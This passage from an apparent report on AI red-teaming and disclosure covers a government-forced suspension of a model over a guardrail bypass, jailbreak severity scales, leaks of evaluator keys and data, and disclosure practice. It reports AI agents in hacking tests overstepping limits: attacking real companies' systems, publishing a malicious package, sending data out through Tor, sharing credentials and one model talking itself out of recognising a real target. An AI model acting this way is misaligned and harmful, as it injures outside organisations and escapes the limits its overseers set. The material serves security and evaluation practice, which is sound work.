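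Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June about a report on a way to bypass Fable's guardrails, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. The administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details.

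The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Under export control rules, it barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

#### The government's grounds

The letter gave no specific details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from officials and unnamed sources. One official told Axios that the administration didn't see other companies' models as national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar that Mythos set. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the shutdown would never have happened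 if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, gave a similar account on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, which summarises this account, also cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor did not name its sources, and the evidence for the suspicion was unclear.

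#### The objections

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. No tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable in thousands of hours of testing. Anthropic also argued that no developer can currently prevent every narrow jailbreak, so recalling models for this reason would stop nearly all new releases. It said it relied on monitoring to catch what got through, and had started keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to support this.

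Anthropic also asked Katie Moussouris, founder of the vulnerability-management company Luta Security, to review Amazon's report (Fortune, 2026). She had helped write the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities and sat on a Commerce Department advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she called the directive misguided. The researchers had got the model to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs, as defenders do every day. In her view, removing that ability would make the model worse at defence, and attackers would still have foreign and open models that the controls couldn't reach.

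She told the Washington Examiner, in *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), that the researchers had used only known vulnerabilities and code they had planted flaws in themselves. The report discussed no new vulnerabilities in real software. Her account calls for some caution because Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but she was apparently the only outside expert who had read the report at that point.

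#### What access Amazon's researchers had

The researchers seem to have had black-box access, since nothing in the published accounts suggests that they saw Fable's internals or its classifier scores. According to Luta Security, they sent requests to Fable, Mythos and Opus, an older Claude line, and then turned the output into test scripts in several manual steps. Unlike most customers, they had access to Mythos, which was open only to selected partners. Mythos is a less guarded version of the same model, so it could have shown them what Fable's guardrails were blocking, but Moussouris doesn't describe the bypass as depending on it.

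So an ordinary customer could probably have found and used the bypass. In the terms of the worked example, its probability of working on the public product was close to 1, and keeping it secret would not have stopped others from finding it for long. Its danger depended almost entirely on how much dangerous capability it unlocked.

The evidence on that question favours Anthropic. In tests described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, a fact Anthropic had not mentioned in its first statement. Every other model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

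These tests compare the models only on the flaws in Amazon's report, which many models could find, so they don't show whether the technique would have worked on harder flaws that only Mythos could find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but a more convincing test would have been to try it on problems that Mythos solves and weaker models don't. If Fable had solved those too, the government's alarm would have been much easier to justify. The suspected use by a Chinese-linked group doesn't show that the bypass was dangerous, because the group would have gained nothing if the bypass only gave it abilities it already had.

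#### The new classifier

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the export controls on both models. Fable returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained in close cooperation with the government. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new guardrails and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old guardrails were already that strong, it is hard to tell how much the new classifier added.

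The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase, but even a small one could outweigh the benefit. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 is a real attempt to use the bypass, and the classifier stops 99% of those attempts but blocks an extra 1% of harmless requests. It would then block about 100 harmless requests for every real attempt.

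Moussouris had predicted this kind of drawback. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she objected that coding and debugging are the daily work of defenders, most of whom will never qualify for Mythos. She also feared that other US developers would adopt oversensitive guardrails to avoid export controls of their own. Her argument is strongest for a bypass like this one, because if many other models can do the same task, blocking it in Fable hinders defenders and barely slows attackers.

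### A scale for severity

The dispute was hard to settle partly because the company and the government had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Software security has long had a severity scale for flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In July, Anthropic published an early version of a similar scale for jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), drafted with its Glasswing partners, who include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

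The level depends on four scores:

| Criterion | High score | Low or zero score |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain** | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up | The attacker gets nothing beyond existing tools |
| **Breadth of capability gain** | The technique works on many targets, tasks or types of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| **Ease of weaponization** | It works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
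| **Discoverability** | It is already public, or nearly as easy to find as if it were | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret |

Adding up the scores gives a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or widespread it is. Assessors may raise the provisional level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single very dangerous output, no fix expected soon, and the possibility of combining the jailbreak with other unfixed ones. The time needed for a fix therefore counts only if assessors choose to consider it. The four criteria don't cover whether monitoring would catch the attacker or whether the jailbreak transfers to other developers' models.

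If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's bypass would have been rated CJS-0, because weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic therefore drafted a scale on which the finding that had shut down its own product would probably get the lowest rating. That doesn't make the criterion wrong, and Amazon was one of the partners. But the government might well have disputed that rating in June, and a scale can't settle such a dispute unless both sides accept the tests behind the score.

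#### A moving baseline

Capability gain depends on the date as well as the jailbreak. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell today scores zero, because every scanner already detects it.

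The baseline for hacking rose considerably in September 2026. Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) examined GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build complete cyber exploits on its own. In simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed its guardrails 64% to 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their guardrails on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but Fasano and colleagues also cite CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model it had assessed.

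If a jailbreak of a commercial model only unlocks things GLM-5.3 can also do, it now gives attackers much less than it would have in June. Its rating should fall, even though nobody has fixed it and the world is no safer. A developer might then decide to leave it unfixed, which may be reasonable for routine defensive tasks. The lower rating would be a poor reason to stop checking, though, because the same jailbreak may unlock much more in the next model.

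#### The industry version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, in Tom's Hardware, notes that it closely resembles Anthropic's draft. The four criteria, each scored from 0 to 3, are nearly the same as the draft's. Capability gain and scope make up the severity rating, ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up the likelihood rating, and the two ratings combine into a final rating from low to critical.

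Some of the definitions are more concrete than Anthropic's. A jailbreak gets 3 for capability gain if it lets the model carry out cyberattacks about as well as it could without guardrails. It gets 3 for scope if it works without a redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. Capability gain again matters most and limits the effect of the other scores. The developer should still deal with a jailbreak that gets zero for capability gain, but its ordinary policies and security ratings are enough for that.

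The Forum is taking comments on the framework until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then, according to Tom's Hardware. It also plans to test this first version against different jailbreaks, Kumari reports in *Explained*. The framework and Anthropic's draft both cover only cybersecurity, so neither rates bypasses that help with biological or chemical weapons.

Outside evaluators should be particularly careful with the discovery score. Under the Forum's framework, a jailbreak gets 0 if finding it takes elevated access, such as a privileged tester's account, and 3 if anyone can look it up. Anthropic's draft also gives 0 to a technique that a trusted reporter is keeping secret. A low score makes sense while the technique stays secret, but a leak could move it from the bottom of the range to the top in a day. An evaluator with deep access should therefore rate each jailbreak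 twice, once as a secret and once as if it were public, and use the public rating to decide how carefully to store it.

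## Keeping findings and unguarded access from leaking

An evaluation team has usually held dangerous material for weeks before it starts rating its jailbreaks. The first item it receives is normally an API key, a string of characters that a program sends with each request to show that it may use the model. Anyone who copies the key to a helpful-only model can use that model from anywhere until somebody cancels the key. The team therefore has to decide who may use a key, and on which machines, before the developer sends it.

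METR has published its rules for handling such material and an account of two later security incidents, so readers can compare the rules with what happened.

### Sorting keys and data by sensitivity

METR (2026) sorts what it holds into four categories, from least to most sensitive:

| Category | Data | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| **Published** | Published transcripts and results | None |
| **Generic model access** | Unpublished results and transcripts from public models | Keys to public models |
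| **Sensitive model access** | Results and outputs from private models, or with hidden chain of thought | Keys to private models, hidden chain of thought or models without production guardrails |
| **Highly sensitive information** | Architecture, training methods, release dates, internal incidents | None |

Keys to an ordinary commercial model and to the same model with its guardrails off fall into different categories, although both give only black-box access. METR keeps the two more sensitive categories behind information barriers and lets researchers work more freely with the other two.

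The order of the top two categories reflects how much a leak would harm the developer. A leaked key to a helpful-only model could help someone hurt people, which is worse than the embarrassment a leaked release date could cause a company. The order matters little at METR, which guards both categories closely, but a team with less money for security should probably protect the key first.

The categories also have a gap for teams that test guardrails. A transcript of a successful jailbreak of a public model is a public model's output, so read literally, it belongs in the second category, which researchers can handle fairly freely. METR calls the four categories simplified and mostly measures abilities, so the gap may never have caused it problems. A team that looks for jailbreaks would need an extra rule that puts working bypasses and harmful answers in a restricted category, whatever model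 they came from.

### Codenames, private copies and a log of slips

In February 2026, METR described the finer scale it uses for everyday work, which has six confidentiality levels ranging from public to siloed within the organisation. Staff put the level at the front of document and channel names so nobody has to remember it. Software stops staff from sharing a document outside METR unless someone has marked it as shareable.

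METR protects information about unreleased models most strictly. It gives each model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean. They call the developer "the playful-panda lab". Only the researchers evaluating a model can generate or read its answers. They work in a private copy of METR's testing code that colleagues on other projects can't open.

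The same arrangement would suit bypass findings, since it limits how many people know a jailbreak and how many accounts a thief could steal it from. When an evaluation ends, though, the team will want to move improvements from its private copy of the code back into the shared code, and it could easily include a script that contains a working attack by mistake.

Many of METR's rules cover ways staff might disclose information. Its policy warns staff about calendar entries that show up on the screens outside meeting rooms, and about betting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. Staff also shouldn't confirm that METR has no access to a model. If they deny having access to three companies' models and decline to answer about a fourth, they reveal that METR has access to the fourth. New staff practise handling awkward questions from a colleague, and METR keeps a log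 of slips and near misses and reviews each one.

METR staff log in with FIDO2 authentication, which resists fake login pages, and most services accept only approved devices. Requests to a model go through METR's relay, which checks that each one is authorised. If the developer's key stays on the relay, no researcher needs a copy on a laptop. METR collects logs from most of its systems and escalates alerts that nobody has resolved within 12 hours.

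These measures contributed to a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers the design of an organisation's controls at one point in time but not how well they work over time.

### Three weeks with a stolen key

In March 2026, a month after METR described these rules, an attacker stole one of its keys. A researcher had stored the key, which gave access to public models, on a personal cloud server used to run AI agents. The researcher meant to require a Google login to reach the server from the internet, but the server's AI-written app had a flaw that silently turned off the login check. A safer design would have locked everyone out when the check failed.

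METR suspects the attacker was searching newly registered websites for exposed keys. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits.

METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed. Its staff were used to heavy usage and strange, often spurious error messages, because large evaluations of unreleased models produce both. Not every user of its usage dashboard could see the requests that the developer had rejected for exceeding a limit. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill, and at that time METR had no way to set a spending limit on such a key.

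The researcher had no access to sensitive models or data, so the stolen key gave access only to models that anyone can pay to use. METR and its security consultant, Calif, found no sign that the attacker got further. If the researcher had had broader access, the attacker might have had three weeks with an unreleased or unguarded model. Limiting the researcher's access didn't prevent the theft, and METR's relay and device controls couldn't protect a key that a researcher had put on a personal server.

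After the theft, METR clarified its policy on putting its keys and data on outside machines. It also introduced a security review for any app a researcher wants to make public and added spending alerts where it could.

Spending alerts work well against thieves who want a lot of free computing. An alert set at $1,000 a day would probably have caught this thief on the first day. But someone who steals a key to a helpful-only model may want only a few answers. At a hypothetical price of ten cents each, 200 questions would cost $20, too little for any spending alert to pick up. For these keys, it makes more sense to raise an alarm whenever an unapproved machine sends a request, however small.

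### Sensitive transcripts in the wrong database

METR's other incident began in early May, when someone warned it that hackers were targeting it. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to leading models. METR saw them make heavy use of AI agents to probe its public systems for weaknesses and try to trick its staff into giving up their logins. It shut down nearly all its public services and cut off staff access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone.

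Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database query tool through the website where it publishes transcripts. The tool was supposed to return only public data, but a bug also allowed access to unpublished results. This was more serious than it should have been because someone had mistakenly put sensitive model data in the database, which was meant to hold none.

An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR took the tool offline and paid a reward. METR had already taken the tool down once, during the first days of the attack, but put it back without noticing the bug.

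The attackers had interacted briefly with the tool, but METR found no indication that they discovered the bug or saw any private data. To reach the sensitive transcripts, they would have had to find the bug, work out which transcripts mattered and download them without triggering an error message. METR considers this highly unlikely, though that is its own judgement. Before publication, METR showed its account to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes at their request. But if METR had wanted to hide the matter, it could have left out the misplaced data altogether.

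The separation of data held in March because the researcher had no sensitive material that could leak. In May it failed at the sorting stage, because the barriers around the sensitive categories don't protect a transcript that someone has misfiled.

METR now runs its public services in a separate environment, so that a mistake in one of them can't expose internal data. This would contain a similar bug, but it doesn't stop people from misfiling transcripts. A database could reduce that risk by accepting transcripts only from public models on an approved list. It would then reject transcripts from any unlisted model by default, including new models with codenames.

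METR also hired a security lead, shortened the life of its credentials and set up monitoring for unusual use of keys.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Some outsiders other than evaluators also have access to restricted models. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release, to about 40 companies to help them strengthen their security. Bloomberg soon reported that a small group in a private Discord chat had been using it since the day of the announcement (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

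Anthropic confirmed only part of this. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through an outside vendor's environment. The details come from Bloomberg, which reported that the group got in partly through a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group then guessed where the model was, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks but still had access when the story appeared.

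If Bloomberg's account is right, the contractor's login gave much more access than the job required, and the model was protected partly by keeping its location secret. METR's codenames help against gossip, but they wouldn't have helped here unless the system at the guessable address had also checked who was requesting access.

David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have breached the model, which is a guess. His argument about the number of people with access is stronger, and it also applies to evaluators, because a developer that gives ten organisations a helpful-only model depends on the security of the weakest one.

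### Harm without a leak

An evaluator can keep every key secret and still cause harm, because an unguarded model may act on the outside world during the test. Models did this during tests at UK AISI and Irregular, and the incidents came to light in July 2026.

#### UK AISI's tests

In the hacking tests described earlier, UK AISI gave its agents internet access so they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. UK AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The five other models tested took no unauthorised actions.

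UK AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it admits it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. That can't be the full explanation, because some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but gave no rules for using the internet.

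The agents also leaked credentials to one another. One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, along with accounts that later agents found and used. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another developer's agent had left in public view. UK AISI had isolated the test machines from its other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them, but the runs were still connected through the open internet.

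The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. On 28 July UK AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. Later that day it disabled access to the models for all users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, as Pinsent Masons reports.

The response was quick, but the alert came from general monitoring, and the test itself had no dedicated monitoring in the three days before the alert. UK AISI is now building monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. It will also require a reason for each grant of internet access, limit what agents can reach, and check that each task has a permitted solution. It has scanned around 40,000 old transcripts for earlier cases, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers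 in UK cyber test*.

#### Irregular's tests

Irregular's test environment had internet access by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic's prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. The models mostly treated the real systems they came across as part of the exercise.

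In the most serious case, Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Separately, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

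Anthropic had turned off its classifiers and monitoring for these tests but left the models' safety training in place, so these were not helpful-only models. The training gave uneven protection. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but convinced itself otherwise. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that the target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic warns against reading much into three cases, but these cases give little reason to rely on a model's own judgement as a barrier, and still less if the model is helpful-only.

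The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and nobody noticed any of them until late July. Anthropic found them only because the Hugging Face break-in prompted it to review 141,006 past test runs. By then it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected anything. Anthropic later raised its count from three incidents to four. In a much wider search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed that their models had attacked real systems during Irregular's tests, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

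| | UK AISI | Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| **Internet access** | Deliberate | Accidental |
| **What the agents knew** | Which networks they could attack, but no rules for the internet | Wrongly, that they had no internet access |
| **Time before detection** | About three days | Up to about three months |
| **How it came to light** | An alert about unusual traffic | A later review of transcripts |
| **Known harm** | None found | Unauthorised access to real organisations' systems |

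Anthropic believes the guardrails on its released models would have blocked this behaviour. Evaluators have good reason to switch those guardrails off, but the guardrails also protect people outside the test. Once they are off, the test environment has to provide that protection. Switching off only what the test requires would help. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model can write malware may need the cybersecurity classifiers off but does not need a working internet connection.

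#### Why the logs didn't give it away

A hacking test is hard to monitor because nearly everything in it looks like an attack. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor flags 99% of the runs that go wrong and 5% of the others. In 10,000 runs with one real incident, staff would have to read through about 500 false alarms to find it.

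Monitoring where the traffic goes is much easier. In an environment that should have no internet access, any connection to an outside address is a fault, whatever the agent intended. UK AISI's alert worked roughly this way, and the first stage of Anthropic's wider search looked for public internet addresses. An even simpler precaution is to try to reach an outside address from inside the environment before each run. Anthropic lists checking internet connections beforehand among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. If a test needs the internet, the evaluator can allow a short list of destinations and treat a connection to any other as a fault.

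#### Irregular's changes and its critics

Irregular disabled the evaluation and reviewed its logs. It promised to have people review more of the models' activity, to agree more clearly with customers on each test's setup, and to recheck fictional names before every run. Semafor reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Irregular had also cut off all internet access for the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them. The company still argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet.

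Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained to The Record that outsiders couldn't check anything in Irregular's account, which gave no dates and no total number of incidents. He also pointed out that checking names repeatedly helps only if the real website appeared after Irregular designed the test. If the first check was careless, Irregular needs a better first check. Irregular hasn't made clear which of the two happened.

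OpenAI is also reviewing how it handles outside tests, including how it decides whether to grant requests for internet access or reduced guardrails and when a test has to stop.

### Which controls would have helped

Hurel and colleagues recommend technical, procedural and contractual controls for six of their seven security risks and for weaponisation. They drew up the list before most of these incidents became public, so the incidents make a fair test of it. These controls from their list fit the failures best:

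| Failure | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| **METR's stolen key** | Automatic expiry | Monitoring for unusual use | Security assessment before access |
| **METR's misplaced transcripts** | Tools that detect sensitive data leaving | Rules for storing and keeping transcripts | Data destruction |
| **Mythos Preview, as Bloomberg reported it** | Least privilege (no more access than the job needs) | Vetting and regular access checks | Duty to report breaches |
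| **UK AISI's tests** | Environments that let nothing out | Review of sessions | Joint security standards |
| **Irregular's tests** | Environments that let nothing out | Review of sessions | Joint security standards |

Monitoring would have helped most with the stolen key. Automatic expiry would have limited the damage, but the attacker had also set up lasting access to the researcher's server and might have stolen any new key stored there. Multifactor authentication, which is also on the list, would have made no difference, because it protects people when they log in, and a program that sends a key doesn't log in. Hurel and colleagues' own example of stolen credentials also involved a program that connected without logging in. In 2025, thieves took the tokens that a sales chatbot called Drift used to connect to other companies' Salesforce accounts, and copied large amounts of customer data.

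Destroying the data would have been the most dependable remedy for the misplaced transcripts, because it works even if nobody notices the mistake. Detection tools help only if they can recognise sensitive data, and a transcript from an unreleased model looks much like any other.

If Bloomberg's report on Mythos Preview was right, least privilege would probably have been enough, because the contractor's login wouldn't have given access to the model. It is less clear that vetting would have helped, since a background check might turn up a criminal record but is unlikely to reveal that someone will show a new model to friends online.

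An environment that lets nothing out would have prevented the harm at both UK AISI and Irregular. Hurel and colleagues list it as a protection against model theft by people. Their paper mainly covers what people do, deliberately or by accident, rather than a model's own misbehaviour. Someone who followed the list could therefore have isolated a model's weights but left the hacking tests online. The list needs an entry for agents that act outside the test, with network controls and monitoring that can stop a run.

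Contracts helped least while these failures were happening, but they can prevent some misunderstandings. If Anthropic and Irregular had written down which machines were allowed to reach the internet, and both had then checked that statement, they would probably have discovered their disagreement before the first run.

Hurel and colleagues also make developers responsible for all the technical controls and have developers and evaluators share responsibility for most of the others. This works for expiry dates and spending limits, which the developer has to build into its keys, but it works poorly for the METR and Irregular failures, which began on machines the developer didn't run. Evaluators need their own list of technical duties, starting with rules on where they may store a key.

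### When the testing ends

Access that nobody needs any more creates risk with no benefit. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, a checklist for the end of each contract and a search for dormant accounts. METR removes access when people leave a project and uses periodic reviews to find any access it failed to remove.

The access key, the jailbreaks and the harmful answers from a test should be removed at different times. The key can expire when testing stops, because the developer can issue a new one if it wants the evaluator to test a fix. The evaluator needs to keep the text of a jailbreak until it has tested the fix, preferably encrypted and away from the other files, because nobody can check the fix without it. It can delete harmful answers much sooner, once someone has graded them, because it usually needs only the grades and the answers stay dangerous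 even after the developer has fixed the guardrail.

No evaluator's bypass finding leaked in any of the incidents described here or in the examples in Hurel and colleagues' paper. This is only weak evidence that such leaks are rare, because, as Hurel and colleagues point out, companies disclose few incidents and no comprehensive system exists for reporting them publicly. A leaked jailbreak would also be hard to recognise, because it looks the same as one that a stranger found independently, whereas using a stolen key leaves a record.

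### What people remember

Hurel and colleagues' controls for jailbreaks would do little about a bypass that a person can remember. The technical controls, such as isolated fine-tuning, protect against someone altering the model, but a jailbreak is only text and works without altering it. A time limit on testing ends the tester's special access, but a jailbreak that transfers to the public product will still work from an ordinary account. Deleting files and using secure enclaves don't help if the method is short enough to remember. Disclosure agreements and vetting may make people less likely to reveal the method, but can't prevent them from doing so.

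The team can limit how many people know about a jailbreak. If each person who knows it has an independent 1% chance of letting it slip within a year, the chance that it gets out is about 3% with three people and about 26% with 30. METR shows a model's answers only to the researchers on the evaluation, which helps protect against careless talk as well as theft. Most colleagues and most people at the developer can do their work with only a description of the general type of weakness and its success rate.

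Keeping the group small only delays a leak. A jailbreak that someone remembers stays dangerous until the developer fixes the weakness in every product where it works, and the developer can't start until the evaluator reports it.

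## Reporting a bypass to developers, governments and the public

Under coordinated disclosure, the standard procedure in software security, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the people who can fix it, gives them time to do so, and only then publishes. Evaluators can follow most of this procedure for a bypass. However, its fixed deadline fits badly because a guardrail weakness can come back after a fix, and so does its assumption that one company can fix the problem for everyone.

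### The private report

The developer needs more detail than anyone else will get. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) is a reasonable model for evaluators, though it covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's software. OpenAI's reports typically give the flaw's impact, the affected versions and, where possible, steps to reproduce it or a working demonstration. A security engineer other than the finder reviews each report before OpenAI sends it. OpenAI prefers private channels and by default avoids public bug trackers.

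For a jailbreak, the "affected version" has to include the model's name, the date, the product and, if the evaluator knows, which safety classifiers were running. The report should contain the jailbreak's exact wording and the number of attempts and successes. It should also state what access the evaluator used to find the jailbreak and what access someone would need to use it, so that the developer can judge how urgent the fix is.

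The evaluator can leave most of the harmful answers out of its report to the developer. The developer can reproduce them from the jailbreak, so the evaluator can send grades instead and offer to review a sample on the developer's own systems if the developer disputes the grades. It also makes sense to leave out the names of other companies' products that have the same weakness until those companies have fixed it.

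### Setting a deadline

OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* requires people who report software flaws in the company's systems to keep the details confidential until its security team authorises their release. OpenAI aims to do so within 90 days but doesn't guarantee it. When OpenAI itself reports a flaw to another company, it usually waits for that company's consent before publishing, but in certain circumstances it may inform third parties or the public without consent. An evaluator could fairly ask a developer for the same exception.

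A fixed deadline suits ordinary software because a flaw is usually a mistake in particular lines of code. Once the vendor corrects those lines, the demonstration stops working, and later versions normally keep the correction. Guardrail fixes carry over less reliably to new models. Refusal training produces tendencies spread across a model's weights, and the developer has to produce them again in each new model it trains. A classifier can be reused unchanged, but it may perform worse if the new model phrases harmful answers in ways that weren't in its training data.

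New models also arrive quickly. Suppose an evaluator had reported a weakness in Claude Fable 5 on its release day, 9 June 2026, with a 90-day deadline. The evaluator could have published on 7 September. Anthropic launched a newer model, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, so a fix tested only on Fable 5 might have been out of date before the deadline.

The evaluator and the developer could instead agree to publish some of the information on a set date and the rest once a condition is met. After 90 days, for example, the evaluator could disclose that the weakness exists, how often the bypass works and whether the developer has fixed it. The method would stay private until it no longer works on any current model the evaluator can test. Announcing an unfixed weakness does alert attackers that there is a bypass to find, so the developer might reasonably ask for an extension, giving its reasons in writing.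 But it couldn't keep the weakness secret indefinitely just by leaving it unfixed.

Developers want the rules to include some delay before publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September include time to fix findings first. This is reasonable if the time is limited.

### Retesting the fix

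When the developer reports that it has fixed the weakness, the evaluator should run the jailbreak again through an ordinary account. A few failures don't prove much. If a jailbreak used to work 16 times out of 20 and now fails 20 times out of 20, the fix has clearly lowered the success rate, but the true rate could still be as high as 14%. Bringing that upper limit down to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row.

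The evaluator also needs to try reworded versions of the bypass, in case the developer has blocked one input and left the weakness in place. The evaluator can also send a batch of harmless requests to check whether the fix blocks them too. If it blocks many legitimate questions, such as biology homework, customers will probably complain, and the developer may then loosen the fix without telling the evaluator.

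Sometimes the evaluator can't retest, as happened to UK AISI with the final guardrails on GPT-5.5. An honest report would then describe the bypass as "fixed, according to the developer".

Retesting should continue after the deadline. The simplest way is for the developer to store each reported jailbreak and its variations in a restricted set of tests that it runs on every new model before release, as software companies do with old bugs. The evaluator can then delete its own copy and ask for the results each time instead.

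### Other developers and governments

If a jailbreak works on one company's model, the evaluator should try it on other companies' public products. The evaluator should report privately and separately to each developer whose product is vulnerable, and wait until all of them have finished a fix before publishing anything that would help an attacker. If three developers each have an independent 80% chance of finishing a fix within 90 days, there is only a 51% chance that all three will finish in time.

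Waiting to disclose a bypass achieves less for an open-weight model, because nobody can fix the copies people have already downloaded. But anyone with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away, so a jailbreak adds little to what they could already do. The evaluator should therefore worry mainly about the hosted products.

An evaluator's contract may forbid warning other developers about a bypass. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 define its confidential information to include the evaluator's own work product and the outputs of unreleased models. The evaluator may not disclose any of this without permission. On a plain reading, someone who found a jailbreak while testing an unreleased OpenAI model couldn't warn Anthropic that it also worked on Claude without OpenAI's permission. Evaluators should get permission for such warnings written into the contract before testing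 starts, when nobody knows whose product will prove vulnerable.

Governments need to hear about a bypass if it could help someone make a weapon capable of mass casualties, if attackers seem to be using it already, or if the developer refuses to fix it. An agency that can test models, such as CAISI or UK AISI, may need the full report. Other officials usually need only the general type of weakness, its severity and the status of the fix.

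A report of a bypass should compare what it lets attackers do with what they can do using other models and tools. In the Fable 5 dispute, the government acted within a day of Amazon's call, before the two sides had agreed on whether the bypass gave attackers anything new.

### What the public report contains

The handling of two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent is a good example of the whole sequence. CAISI tested the product in July 2025, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before publishing its account on 12 September. OpenAI disclosed that an attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. It also gave the attack's success rate and described the general approach, but not in enough detail for anyone to repeat it.

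A public finding about a jailbreak could look like this one, which is invented:

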